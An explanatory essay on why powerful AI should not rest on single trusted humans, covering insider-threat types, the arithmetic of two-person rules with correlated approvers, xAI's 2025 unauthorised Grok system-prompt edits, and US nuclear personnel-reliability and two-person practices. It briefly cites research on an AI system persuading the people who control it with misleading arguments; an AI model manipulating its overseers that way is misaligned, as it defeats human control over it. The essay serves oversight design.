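# Avoiding single trusted humans as the control point for powerful AI

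## How control of an AI system comes to rest on one person

In AI governance, a single control point is a person who can copy, change, release, direct or stop an AI system without anyone else's involvement. For example, an engineer at a company whose chatbot serves tens of millions of people may be able to edit the system prompt without a colleague reviewing the change. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user speaks to it. An edit takes a few minutes, and once it is live, every new conversation starts from the altered instructions. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, blamed unapproved prompt edits for two public embarrassments in 2025.

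Banks, armies and hospitals have long worried about insiders, the security term for people with legitimate access who harm their organisation on purpose, under pressure or by mistake. AI raises the stakes mainly because of what an insider can reach. Frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, are expensive to build but cheap to copy, and they are useful for many purposes, including harmful ones. Companies also use their own models in-house, often before the public can (internal deployment), and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that these models can dramatically increase the damage an insider does.

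### Where one person can hold control

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, points out that the weights sit in what amounts to a single computer file. Obtaining that file is functionally equivalent to having trained the model, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars, and whoever copies it can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but a careful thief could go unnoticed because copying the file leaves the original in place.

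Training is another control point, because changes made there end up in the model itself. In 2024 ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, dismissed an intern and then sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that the intern had deliberately sabotaged a team's training runs by altering code, as Mo and Goh (2024) reported for Reuters. ByteDance said the motive was a grievance over how the team shared out its resources, according to the trade publication Marketing-Interactive. The intern denied wrongdoing and blamed another intern. ByteDance also said that rumours of losses of millions of dollars and more than 8,000 graphics processors were "seriously exaggerated". In both accounts, an intern had enough access to disrupt the training of a large model.

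Even when a committee votes on whether to release a model, one executive controls the decision if they can waive a safety test or set the launch date. Plenty of control also rests with people well below the executives. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) examine the decisions that keep a frontier lab in charge of its own models. Their scenarios involve a chief executive who relaxes safety standards, a research director who drops a promising safety project, an engineer who accepts a flawed code change, a security engineer who sets permissions and an analyst who dismisses alerts. The analyst would be near the bottom of an organisation chart, but if nobody else reads the alerts, the analyst decides whether anyone hears of a problem.

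A company wants it to be hard for one person to copy, alter or release a model, but it may want it to be easy for one person to shut down a model that is misbehaving, because waiting for a second signature takes time. A needless or malicious shutdown also does harm. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sorts security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use, and notes that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user. Still, a company can usually switch a model back on but cannot take back a copied file, which is a reason to guard the weights more heavily than the off switch.

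### Five ways a trusted person fails

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as someone who betrays an organisation's trust by misusing, or intending to misuse, the access it gave them to things it values, in a way that could do damage. They mainly aim to apply ideas from personnel security, the vetting and supervision of trusted staff, to AI systems, but they begin with what practitioners know about people.

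The most obvious case is a malicious person, who may have a grudge, a buyer or a cause. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned against their employer after they joined, though some people do arrive with a plan. Neither popularity nor a security job is good evidence that someone can be trusted. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* warns managers of a "halo effect", in which a popular employee is also assumed to be honest. In one database that the guide cites, guards account for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

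A person who bears no grudge may still be coerced, for example by a gang or a foreign state that threatens a relative or holds a damaging secret. According to Martin and Mercer, insiders have the greatest potential for harm when a capable outside power recruits and directs them.

An engineer can cause harm through error or impairment, without any adversary involved. They might paste the wrong instructions into the live system, or make a bad decision because they are exhausted, drunk or ill. *Insiders pose highest risk to nuclear security*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, warns against assuming that only consciously malicious acts matter.

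An honest, sober and careful person can still act on a falsehood. A forged message from a superior is a familiar example. Levy and colleagues are concerned with a newer one, in which an AI system uses a misleading argument to persuade the person responsible for controlling AI.

Martin and Mercer's definition does not cover absence, because it involves no betrayal. The only administrator who can cancel a stolen password may be on a flight, or the only executive authorized to order a shutdown may be in hospital. Colleagues are also tempted to work around an absence, for example by sharing a login, which creates control points that nobody has listed.

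### Screening, splitting and watching

An organisation can choose its people more carefully, ensure that no single person's decision is enough, or watch what people do with their access. Martin and Mercer divide protective measures by when they apply. Pre-trust measures are checks on identity, criminal record, work history, and perhaps debts before the organisation grants access. In-trust measures apply afterwards and include confidential channels for colleagues' concerns and software that flags unusual behaviour or transfers of data. They place "foundations" such as governance and culture underneath both.

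If most malicious insiders become malicious after joining, even a flawless background check at hiring will miss most of them. It is also hard to predict who will change. Martin and Mercer say that traits such as narcissism and psychopathy are associated with only a slightly higher risk, and that practitioners still struggle to find reliable early signs. Monitoring behavior can catch people who change, but alerts can come late, and one that arrives after someone has copied the weights is useful mainly for legal action.

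Splitting authority has features of both pre-trust and in-trust measures, because the organisation sets it up in advance but it operates at the moment of the act. It works even if nobody knows which employee is untrustworthy. The classic example is the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people for a sensitive act, each able to recognise and stop a wrong act by the other. In the digital version, two-party control, a second person must approve a request for access before the system grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder called the underlying principle "separation of privilege". If a lock needs two keys held by different people, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" can open it. Coercion also fails unless the coercer can reach both keyholders.

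Requiring two people instead of one makes absence a bigger problem. If each is unavailable 5% of the time, independently, a decision that needs both stalls almost 10% of the time. The usual workaround is to let any two members of a larger group act.

### What a second person is worth

A simple probability calculation shows roughly how much splitting authority can reduce the risk of misuse, and how that benefit can disappear. Let p be the probability that a given person turns out to be willing to misuse their access over some period. The political scientist Scott Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that insider threats are "low-probability, high-consequence events", so p should be small. Nobody has measured it for AI companies. The value used here, p = 0.001 or one person in a thousand, is illustrative, as are all the results calculated from it.

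Suppose n people can each act alone, and each has an independent probability p of being unreliable. The chance that at least one is unreliable is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 50 people who are each 99.9% reliable, that chance is about 4.9%, or roughly one in twenty.

If two people are required, a bad employee needs an accomplice, so the act is possible only if at least two of the 50 are bad. The chance that none are bad is 95.12%, and the chance that exactly one is bad is 50 × 0.001 × 0.999^49, or 4.76%. That leaves about a 0.12% chance of two or more, roughly one-fortieth of 4.9%. Screening that halved p would only reduce the 4.9% to 2.5%.

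The 0.12% is too high in that two bad employees must also find each other and hold the right permissions. But it leaves out the risk that a single bad employee fools an honest approver. If honest approvers approve one bad request in ten, and the bad employee gets one try, the total risk rises to about 0.6%.

The larger problem is independence. Two colleagues share an employer, often a manager, and sometimes a grievance, and one bribe or one lie may reach both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one event or falsehood that defeats several safeguards or approvers at once. For a single pair, let r be the correlation between "the first is bad" and "the second is bad". Correlation is covariance divided by variance, which here means r = (P(both bad) − p²) / (p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

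P(both bad) = p² + rp(1 − p)

With r = 0 and p = 0.001, this probability is one in a million. With r = 0.1, a fairly weak correlation, it is about one in 9,900, roughly 100 times as high.

| Correlation r | Chance that both are bad (p = 0.001) | Multiple of the independent figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 19,600 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 101 |
| 0.143 | 1 in 7,000 | 144 |
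| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 500 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the bottom row, the second person adds no protection. Correlation also weakens a two-person rule in the group of 50. In the beta-binomial, a common model of correlated events, r = 0.1 raises the chance of at least two bad people from 0.12% to about 1%. It also lowers the chance of at least one from 4.9% to about 1.7%, because bad people now come in clusters, which a two-person rule is least effective against.

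Nuclear engineers have long applied the same formula to human error. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from a 1983 handbook, puts the chance of a second failure, given a first, at p + r(1 − p). Multiplying this by p gives the chance of both failures. THERP sets r at 5%, 14.3% or 50% for low, moderate and high dependence, but Yang and Park (2026) note in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that these values never had a documented technical basis. Their own preliminary estimates, from student operators on a nuclear plant simulator, ranged from about 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. One student performed both actions in each trial, no pair had more than 16 trials, and every pair listed had at least one double failure, which pushes the estimates up. These figures therefore cannot be used as estimates for two approvers, but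 they suggest that r = 0.1 is not an exaggeration.

The formula can also break the laws of probability when the two events are not equally likely, as Herberger and Boring (2016) show in *Human Failure Event Dependence*. If one event has a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.04, the less likely one can occur in at most 5.7% of the cases where the more likely one does, but THERP's "complete dependence" would put that figure at 100%. The formula holds for two equally reliable people. Herberger and Boring add that dependence can be negative, so that one error makes the next less likely. For example, an approver who has just caught a colleague's mistake may well be more alert for a while.

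Approvers can fail together because they share a mindset, according to *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), a guide for nuclear risk analysts. Whaley and Kelly expect a second checker's failure to depend on the operator's when the checker stands beside the operator, knows and trusts them, and has no form to work through. A different crew or a long gap in time does not guarantee independence, because an organisation's culture can spread the same wrong belief across crews and over time. New information breaks the dependence if it is strong enough to change the checker's understanding of the situation. An approver who reads the altered system prompt is therefore probably a much better check than one who reads a colleague's summary of it.

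### Acting alone and having to agree

Talk of "spreading control" often confuses how many people can act alone with how many must agree. A company that lets 50 engineers edit a system prompt has spread control in a sense, but it has created 50 single control points and taken on the 4.9% risk. Few people should be able to act alone, and sensitive acts should require more than one person's agreement. Saltzer and Schroeder have a principle for each. "Least privilege" limits how many people can act alone by giving every user only the access the job requires, and "separation of privilege" is the requirement for the second key.

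Cutting the 50 engineers to five would reduce the risk that at least one is malicious to about 0.5%, and cutting them to a single trusted founder would reduce it to 0.1%. The single founder looks best only if malice is the only risk considered. The founder can still make a mistake, believe a lie or fall ill, and nobody else has the authority to intervene.

Security specialists had a similar argument about guards at nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warned that adding security forces can backfire. In one of Sagan's models, each extra guard reduced every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that a force of six provided no protection. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Bunn accepted that a larger force is more likely to contain an insider, but replied that a small one may not have enough people to run a two-person rule. He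 also replaced Sagan's subtraction with a 15% proportional loss, and effectiveness no longer fell to zero. No public data could settle which model was right. Bunn's point about staffing applies to AI companies, provided the extra people serve as approvers and do not each receive solo access.

A rule that two people must agree may still leave one person able to act alone, because real systems have emergency accounts and someone maintains the approval software. Saltzer and Schroeder described the difficulty with an imaginary user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara can reach a file, one must check whether O'Hara is on the list of permitted users, whether O'Hara can change the list, and whether O'Hara can change who may change it. Similarly, an engineer who needs a colleague's approval to edit the system prompt, but who alone decides which colleagues can approve, still controls the prompt.

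## Grok: prompt changes by one employee

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People use it in its own app and on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can tag it in a thread and get a public answer. In 2025, xAI blamed employees for two unapproved edits to Grok's prompt. Both edits pushed its answers in a direction that suited Musk, although no reporting has shown that he ordered either one.

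### February 2025: an instruction to ignore sources

xAI let users read Grok's prompt, and in February X users found a new line in it that told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the change and said that an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

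Babuschkin concluded that the system was working as it should, which was fair as far as detection went, since outsiders spotted the line and xAI withdrew it. But nothing had stopped one employee from changing what Grok told the public about the company's owner, and appealing to company culture did not fix that.

### May 2025: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. For several hours, the bot's replies to unrelated questions kept bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which Musk has repeatedly amplified. Users had asked about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and also got an answer about white genocide,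 according to Newsday (2025).

xAI explained itself late on 15 May, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts. It said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's policies and values. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the most important admission: "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". xAI did not name the employee. Nor did it say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out.

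Some of Grok's replies stated that its "creators at xAI" had instructed it to accept white genocide as real, as Nolan and Smith (2025) reported in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*. One reply to the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci included the text of the supposed instruction. But when CNBC asked whether xAI had programmed it to promote the idea, Grok said no. These replies are weak evidence either way, because a chatbot can repeat what is in its prompt but can also make up a plausible instruction.

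Outsiders suspected that the prompt had been changed before xAI confirmed it. Golbeck noticed that the replies made nearly identical points, although a chatbot's wording normally varies. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and made a mistake that triggered it too often. Two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a bot very fast, without caring about side effects, would edit its prompt. This evidence doesn't identify who wanted the change, since a clumsy edit in the middle of the night could come from an employee acting alone or following a rushed order from a superior.

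### Why a few lines are enough

When a user writes to a chatbot, the company's software combines the system prompt, followed by the conversation, into one text, and the model computes its reply from all of it. Editing the prompt can therefore change the replies without changing the model's weights. Because every request starts from the same stored prompt, an edit reaches every user of that product with their next message. If the new instruction does not specify when it applies, the model receives it with questions about baseball as well as questions about South Africa, which is probably why the May edit misfired so widely.

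Changing the model itself takes much more work than editing its prompt. Developers typically shape a model's answers by having people rank thousands of candidate responses and then training the model to produce the kind that ranked well. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) gives a figure of 33,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. In a 2024 demonstration, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, made its model obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge without using a prompt. Its researchers had to find the parts of the network that represented the bridge and amplify them.

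Stealing a model's weights is also harder than editing its prompt. Grok-1, an older model that xAI released publicly in 2024, is a 318-gigabyte download and needs about 320 gigabytes of graphics memory to run, according to *13 posts tagged "xai"* (2026), a collection of posts by the software developer Simon Willison. A thief has to move a file of that size unnoticed and then find the hardware to run it. The February instruction was about ten words long, and the model it changed was already running on xAI's servers.

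A bad edit is also easy to miss among the good ones. Platformer cites a review of Claude's 17,000-word prompt that found many "hotfixes", snippets added to fix problems discovered after release. Staff who change a prompt this often need a quick way to do it, and an insider can use the same method to make a bad edit. The company can at least restore the old text within minutes.

### Three remedies and an early test

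xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

The promises were first seriously tested less than two months later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that feeds into the Grok bot restored a set of discarded instructions, according to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", PolitiFact reported. xAI later blamed the faulty update, not a rogue employee.

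**Review** is the only one of the three that can prevent a bad edit. In February the employee consulted nobody, and in May someone got around the existing review process. A review requirement is reliable only if software enforces it. The deployment system has to reject any prompt that a second person hasn't approved, and no single administrator should be able to turn that requirement off. xAI promised "additional checks and measures", which is too vague for an outsider to tell whether it built anything like this.

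The July incident exposed a different gap, since someone who reviews every edit to the prompt file can still miss a change elsewhere in the code that decides which instructions reach the model. Whenever any part of the system that assembles the prompt changes, it would be safer to review the finished text the model will receive.

**Publication** of the prompt gives outsiders a chance to notice an edit, though it cannot stop one. At first it worked fairly well. In July 2025 users discovered that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. The company then added a line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis, and Willison could link to the exact change on GitHub. Researchers could use the prompts too. *Don't Change My View* (2025),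 a study of how to detect ideological bias in language models, used Grok 4's deployed prompt as the neutral baseline in one experiment.

However, the prompts that xAI published on GitHub were incomplete. One of the instructions that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts was that Grok is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found no trace of that text in the history of the published prompts, as he reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Before xAI's explanation, he had guessed that two other lines, which xAI had published, were the cause. Anyone who relied on GitHub was therefore studying the wrong instructions. Willison noted that xAI updated the collection by hand and suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

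By mid-2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the collection, listed the last change as six months old, so the public copies were out of date unless xAI had left its live prompts unchanged all that time. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) had credited both Anthropic and xAI with publishing prompts, while OpenAI and Google disclosed none for their leading systems. By April 2026, Willison (2026) was calling Anthropic the only major lab that published the prompts of its chat products. In July 2026, xAI released the code of Grok Build, its programming tool, including the prompts, but as a single snapshot that doesn't show how the prompts had changed.

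Even a complete and current prompt would not reveal every change to Grok. After xAI removed the February instruction, Grok's answers about Musk and Trump were still softer than before the instruction was added. Tests in April found the same, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that further training or adjustments on xAI's servers may be the cause. This is a guess, and new search results might also have changed the answers. When someone asked for openness about these other controls too, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

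**Monitoring** limits how long the harm lasts. In February and May, people outside the company reported the problems, so adding a team to watch Grok's answers at all hours was sensible. The July timeline suggests that noticing a problem is not enough. xAI said it observed the bad responses on the morning of 8 July. The problem had started at 11 p.m. the night before and lasted 16 hours, until 3 p.m. Even if staff noticed only at noon, the bot stayed up for another three hours. Whoever is monitoring Grok needs the authority to switch it off without first getting an executive's approval.

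### When the owner wants the change

All three remedies address the threat of an employee acting without permission, but much of the later evidence concerns changes that followed public complaints from Musk. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer to the same question became "low fertility rates", one of Musk's concerns (New England Public Media, 2025).

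The New York Times tested this influence more systematically by putting 41 political questions, written by the research organisation NORC, to Grok under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how one answer changed. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. In June, after Grok told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July the prompt included an instruction to be "politically incorrect", and in the Times's test Grok associated the left with more violent incidents. xAI withdrew the instruction after the Hitler posts but restored a version of it on 15 July.

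By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. The version that xAI sold to businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave more neutral answers, so the prompt probably caused much of the slant. But about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk could get the prompt changed quickly, but a short instruction did not give precise control over Grok's answers.

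An owner can also change the model itself through training, which is harder for outsiders to trace than prompt changes. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records that Musk publicly asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training Grok. In a 2026 experiment with 7,500 conversations across six AI systems, Timoneda compared Grok 3 with the newer Grok 4.3. Grok 4.3 no longer adapted its answers on abortion to liberal users but still adapted them to conservative ones. An average bias score would have missed this shift. The experiment cannot show whether xAI intended it, because developers disclose too little for outsiders to tell which step of training or deployment produced a behaviour.

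A review rule does little to stop a change the owner requests. The employee who writes the edit and the colleague who approves it both know who wants it, and the owner can dismiss them both. In the earlier calculation, the correlation between these two people is therefore close to 1. Review is still worth having for such changes, because a colleague may catch a badly worded instruction before it reaches the public, and the approval records who asked for what. But to stop the change, the reviewer would need a right to refuse that the owner could not take away. The same problem arises with any leader whom nobody can overrule.

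Publishing the prompts is a more reliable check because it doesn't require anyone inside the company to refuse a change. The "politically incorrect" instruction was visible on GitHub, and access to old prompts allows a test like the Times's to separate the effect of an edit from that of a new model. But the owner can also stop publishing them. Outside researchers can run tests such as Timoneda's without xAI's permission, though these detect a change only after users have been exposed to it.

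Staff warnings have the same weakness as review if the owner can disregard them. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that New Mexico sued Musk personally in December 2026, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. The state alleged that Grok had made sexual images of real children in New Mexico and that warnings from staff had gone unheeded. No court has ruled on those claims. If they are true, employees saw the danger but had no power to stop it.

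## Nuclear weapons: two people for custody, one for the launch order

US rules aim to stop any lone technician or guard from tampering with a nuclear weapon, as one employee did with Grok's prompt. The government vets the people who handle the weapons, re-evaluates them for as long as they hold the job, and removes them from duty when doubts arise. This is called a personnel reliability program. The rules also forbid these people to be alone with a weapon. The order to fire the weapons, however, comes from the president, who needs nobody's agreement.

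### Certifying a weapons worker

The Energy Department, which builds and dismantles the country's nuclear explosives, vets staff and contractors through its Human Reliability Program. The governing regulation is 10 CFR Part 712, which the government publishes online as eCFR's *Human Reliability Program*. The program covers people who work with nuclear explosives, have access to the most sensitive quantities of plutonium or enriched uranium, or guard or transport either. It also covers people who know weak points in transport security. Before adding another kind of job to the list, a manager must check whether tighter controls would make the job less dangerous and use those controls instead where practicable, an application of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "least privilege."

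A technician who applies to work on warheads needs a "Q" clearance, which allows access to top secret nuclear information, and then goes through several reviews. In the first, the supervisor assesses the technician based on personal knowledge. The regulation lists warning signs such as deceit, arrests, recurring money trouble, hostility to colleagues and unusual stress.

A doctor then does a medical assessment. The employer must first give the doctor an analysis of the job's tasks, so the assessment concerns fitness for that particular work. A psychologist interviews the technician every year, with questions that can change depending on the answers, and gives a standard written test every third year.

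The technician also takes a drug test and an alcohol test at the start, and at least one unannounced test of each kind every 12 months. Anyone who does not appear within two hours of being told is treated as having refused the test. A worker with a breath-alcohol result of 0.02 is sent home for 24 hours. People with nuclear explosive duties may not drink in the eight hours before scheduled work. The U.S. Department of Energy introduced random alcohol tests for everyone when it merged two older programs. *Human Reliability Program* (2004), the notice that announced the merger, argued that a worker who misused alcohol could cause an accidental or unauthorised detonation. A supervisor who only suspects drink or drugs needs a second official to agree before ordering a test, which gives the worker some protection against a grudge.

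Next, a management official reads the supervisor's review, the medical findings and the test results together, and a security specialist goes through the technician's personnel security file. A certifying official then decides. A favourable clearance ruling does not entitle anyone to certification, and any doubt counts against the applicant. Certification lasts at most 12 months, after which the reviews start again.

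Problems can develop over 12 months, so the program also relies on workers to report themselves and each other. Workers must immediately disclose any condition that needs medication or treatment. After five days of sick leave, they must see one of the program's doctors or psychologists in person before resuming normal duties. They must also report worrying behaviour in certified colleagues. In a plain-language guide, the U.S. Department of Energy asks them to report anything out of character that might come from drink, drugs, stress or serious personal problems.

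A single supervisor can take a worker off duty who they reasonably believe is unreliable. The supervisor must then keep the worker out of the material areas, even under escort, and notify the management official within 24 hours. The removal is provisional and is not in itself a reason to cut the worker's pay, which makes it easier for a colleague to speak up.

A permanent removal involves many more people. The management official writes up the case, the certifying official recommends a decision, and the senior federal manager at the site decides. The worker has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration or a hearing before an administrative judge, and either side can appeal the judge's decision to an under secretary. At the hearing, the worker must show that the manager was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification.

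One person can therefore stop access quickly, but granting it takes several people. An AI company wants the same arrangement, so that one person can pause a model quickly but copying its weights takes several.

### How the Defense Department's program differs

The armed forces, which hold the deployed weapons, leave more to a single officer. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), which combines Defense Department rules with Air Force additions, calls the PRP "the commander's program" and makes the commander solely accountable for judging who is fit for duty. Medical staff and supervisors pass on what they learn. Only the certifying official can suspend someone, but a second official must approve a decertification, the formal loss of certified status.

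The Energy Department organises its program around yearly recertification. The Defense Department puts more weight on the certifying official's "frequent and consistent" observation of each person. Air Force members who have been away from this observation for more than 60 days, for example on a deployment, have a records check and an interview before returning to active status. ClearanceJobs (2025) reports that people selected for certain command-and-control posts face random lie-detector tests about espionage and similar matters.

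Before the Defense Department's certifying officials can judge anyone else, a reviewing official must screen and certify them too. Even generals must hold certification at the "critical" level to serve as emergency action officers on the aircraft that can launch missiles if the ground crews cannot.

### No lone access

Vetting can miss a problem, and people change between reviews, so both departments add a two-person rule, which they call the two-person concept. The U.S. Department of Energy (2009) described the rule's purpose as keeping any one person from having unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or another crucial asset, in a manual that is no longer in force. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), an order approved in August, sets the department's current requirements for nuclear explosive operations.

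A 2013 U.S. Air Force instruction required both members of a two-person team to be certified under the reliability program, trained in nuclear safety and security, and designated for the task. Both also had to know the task's safety and security requirements and be able to promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure. A trustworthy guard who watches a technician open a warhead but cannot tell a correct step from a wrong one would not meet that standard. The same standard would rule out a manager who approves code without being able to read it.

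The Air Force also required crews to report a violation whenever a lone person in a restricted zone had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if the person had touched nothing. This let commanders learn from lapses before any of them led to sabotage. An AI company could likewise count every occasion on which one employee could have copied the weights alone.

The 2013 instruction let a person act alone in an emergency if there was an immediate threat to people's safety or to the security of the weapon. War exercises did not qualify as emergencies, according to The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*. Without that limit, commanders might have started using the exception for convenience. The Air Force folded the instruction into a broader one, its *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020).

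In the missile force, engineers built the rule into the equipment. Two officers share an underground launch centre, and each must turn a key or switch. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* notes that the two keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed. The officers also need codes that arrive with the launch order, so they could not launch on their own even if they conspired.

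In addition to this arrangement, a Minuteman launch normally takes "votes" from two of the five launch centres in a squadron of 50 missiles. This is a quorum, in which any k of n keyholders can act together but fewer cannot. It prevents a rogue crew in one launch centre from launching alone, and it allows a launch even if three of the five centres are destroyed or out of contact. It also limits the crews' power to refuse, because if three crews reject a presidential order as unlawful, the other two can still carry it out.

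### What the removal figures show

The best long series of results is old. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, collected the Defense Department's annual reports on how many people lost their certification. These are some of the years:

| Year | People in the program | Decertified that year | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
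| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1981 | 109,025 | 5,235 | 4.8% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the 16 years, the military decertified about 66,000 people who had passed the initial screening, which is strong evidence for continuing to evaluate people after they start work. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of the decertifications, mental or behavioural traits for 20%, courts-martial and similar misconduct for 16%, poor attitude for 15%, alcohol for about 10% and negligence for 8%. Hardly any of this resembles the deliberate betrayal in the earlier one-in-a-thousand illustration, so the 3% decertification rate does not mean that 3% of weapons handlers would have sabotaged a weapon.

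The rate is also a poor measure of how well the program worked, because it depends on both how many people become unreliable and how many of those the program catches. A rate of 2.9% could mean that 3% became unreliable and commanders caught nearly all of them, or that 10% did and commanders caught fewer than a third. Similarly, the fall in the 1980s could reflect fewer unreliable people or laxer enforcement. Abrams found no evidence of laxer enforcement and attributed the fall mainly to drug testing and the "zero tolerance" policy of 1981. Surveys did show drug use in the military falling sharply. But the decertification rate stayed near 5% until 1983 and then dropped by more than a quarter in one year, so the policy probably took time to work or something else changed too.

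The 1990 figure does not support Abrams's further conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time, because it counts people whom commanders removed over a whole year. If problems went unnoticed for a year on average, about 1,900 people whom commanders would eventually remove would be on duty at any moment. If the average were a month, there would be about 160. Nobody knows the average delay, and both numbers leave out people whom the program never caught.

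Events at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where about 1,000 people were certified, show some of what the program missed. Between January 1989 and January 1990, according to Abrams, a young Marine shot himself in a guard tower at the weapons facility, and three other men with ties to the base killed seven people between them, after which one of the three killed himself. Two of the killers were fire-control technicians, who help launch a submarine's missiles. All four men had been certified, and recent reviews had found nothing wrong.

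None of the deaths involved a nuclear weapon, and four cases at one base are too few to estimate a failure rate. But the cases do show a failure to pass on warning signs. The Marine had talked about killing himself and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. One technician drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and told people he was a trained assassin. None of this reached anyone who could have removed them. A program that depends on peer reports fails when peers don't make them, which also mattered in the case of Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters.

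Abrams called for several improvements the military had not yet made, including a doctor's examination for every candidate, information for the doctor about the candidate's work, and standard psychological tests. The Energy Department's program now has all three. It is hard to say whether they would have stopped the Bangor killings, since a doctor sees a worker for about an hour, while shipmates live with them for months.

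### Malmstrom: certified people failing together

At the 1990 rate, about one certified person in 35 lost certification within a year. If two crew members' problems were unrelated, both would lose it in only about one pair in 1,200. But crew members' failures can be closely related, as they were at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The Air Force announced in January 2014 that officers there had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests.

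Malmstrom is one of three bases that operate the country's land-based nuclear missiles. Its launch officers had to pass regular tests on missile procedures, and some shared the answers, partly by text message. The Air Force first implicated 34 officers, but by the end of the month the number had risen to 92 of the base's about 190 launch officers. Some had cheated, and others had known and not reported it. The Air Force took them off launch duty while it investigated.

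The officers cheated because they had come to believe they needed 100%. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores in deciding whom to promote. When the Air Force retested its launch officers, nearly all of them passed, so most of the cheats probably knew their jobs. This was a common-cause failure, because the incentive and the habit of saying nothing had both reached everyone. If Malmstrom had paired its officers at random, about 23% of crews would have had two implicated members.

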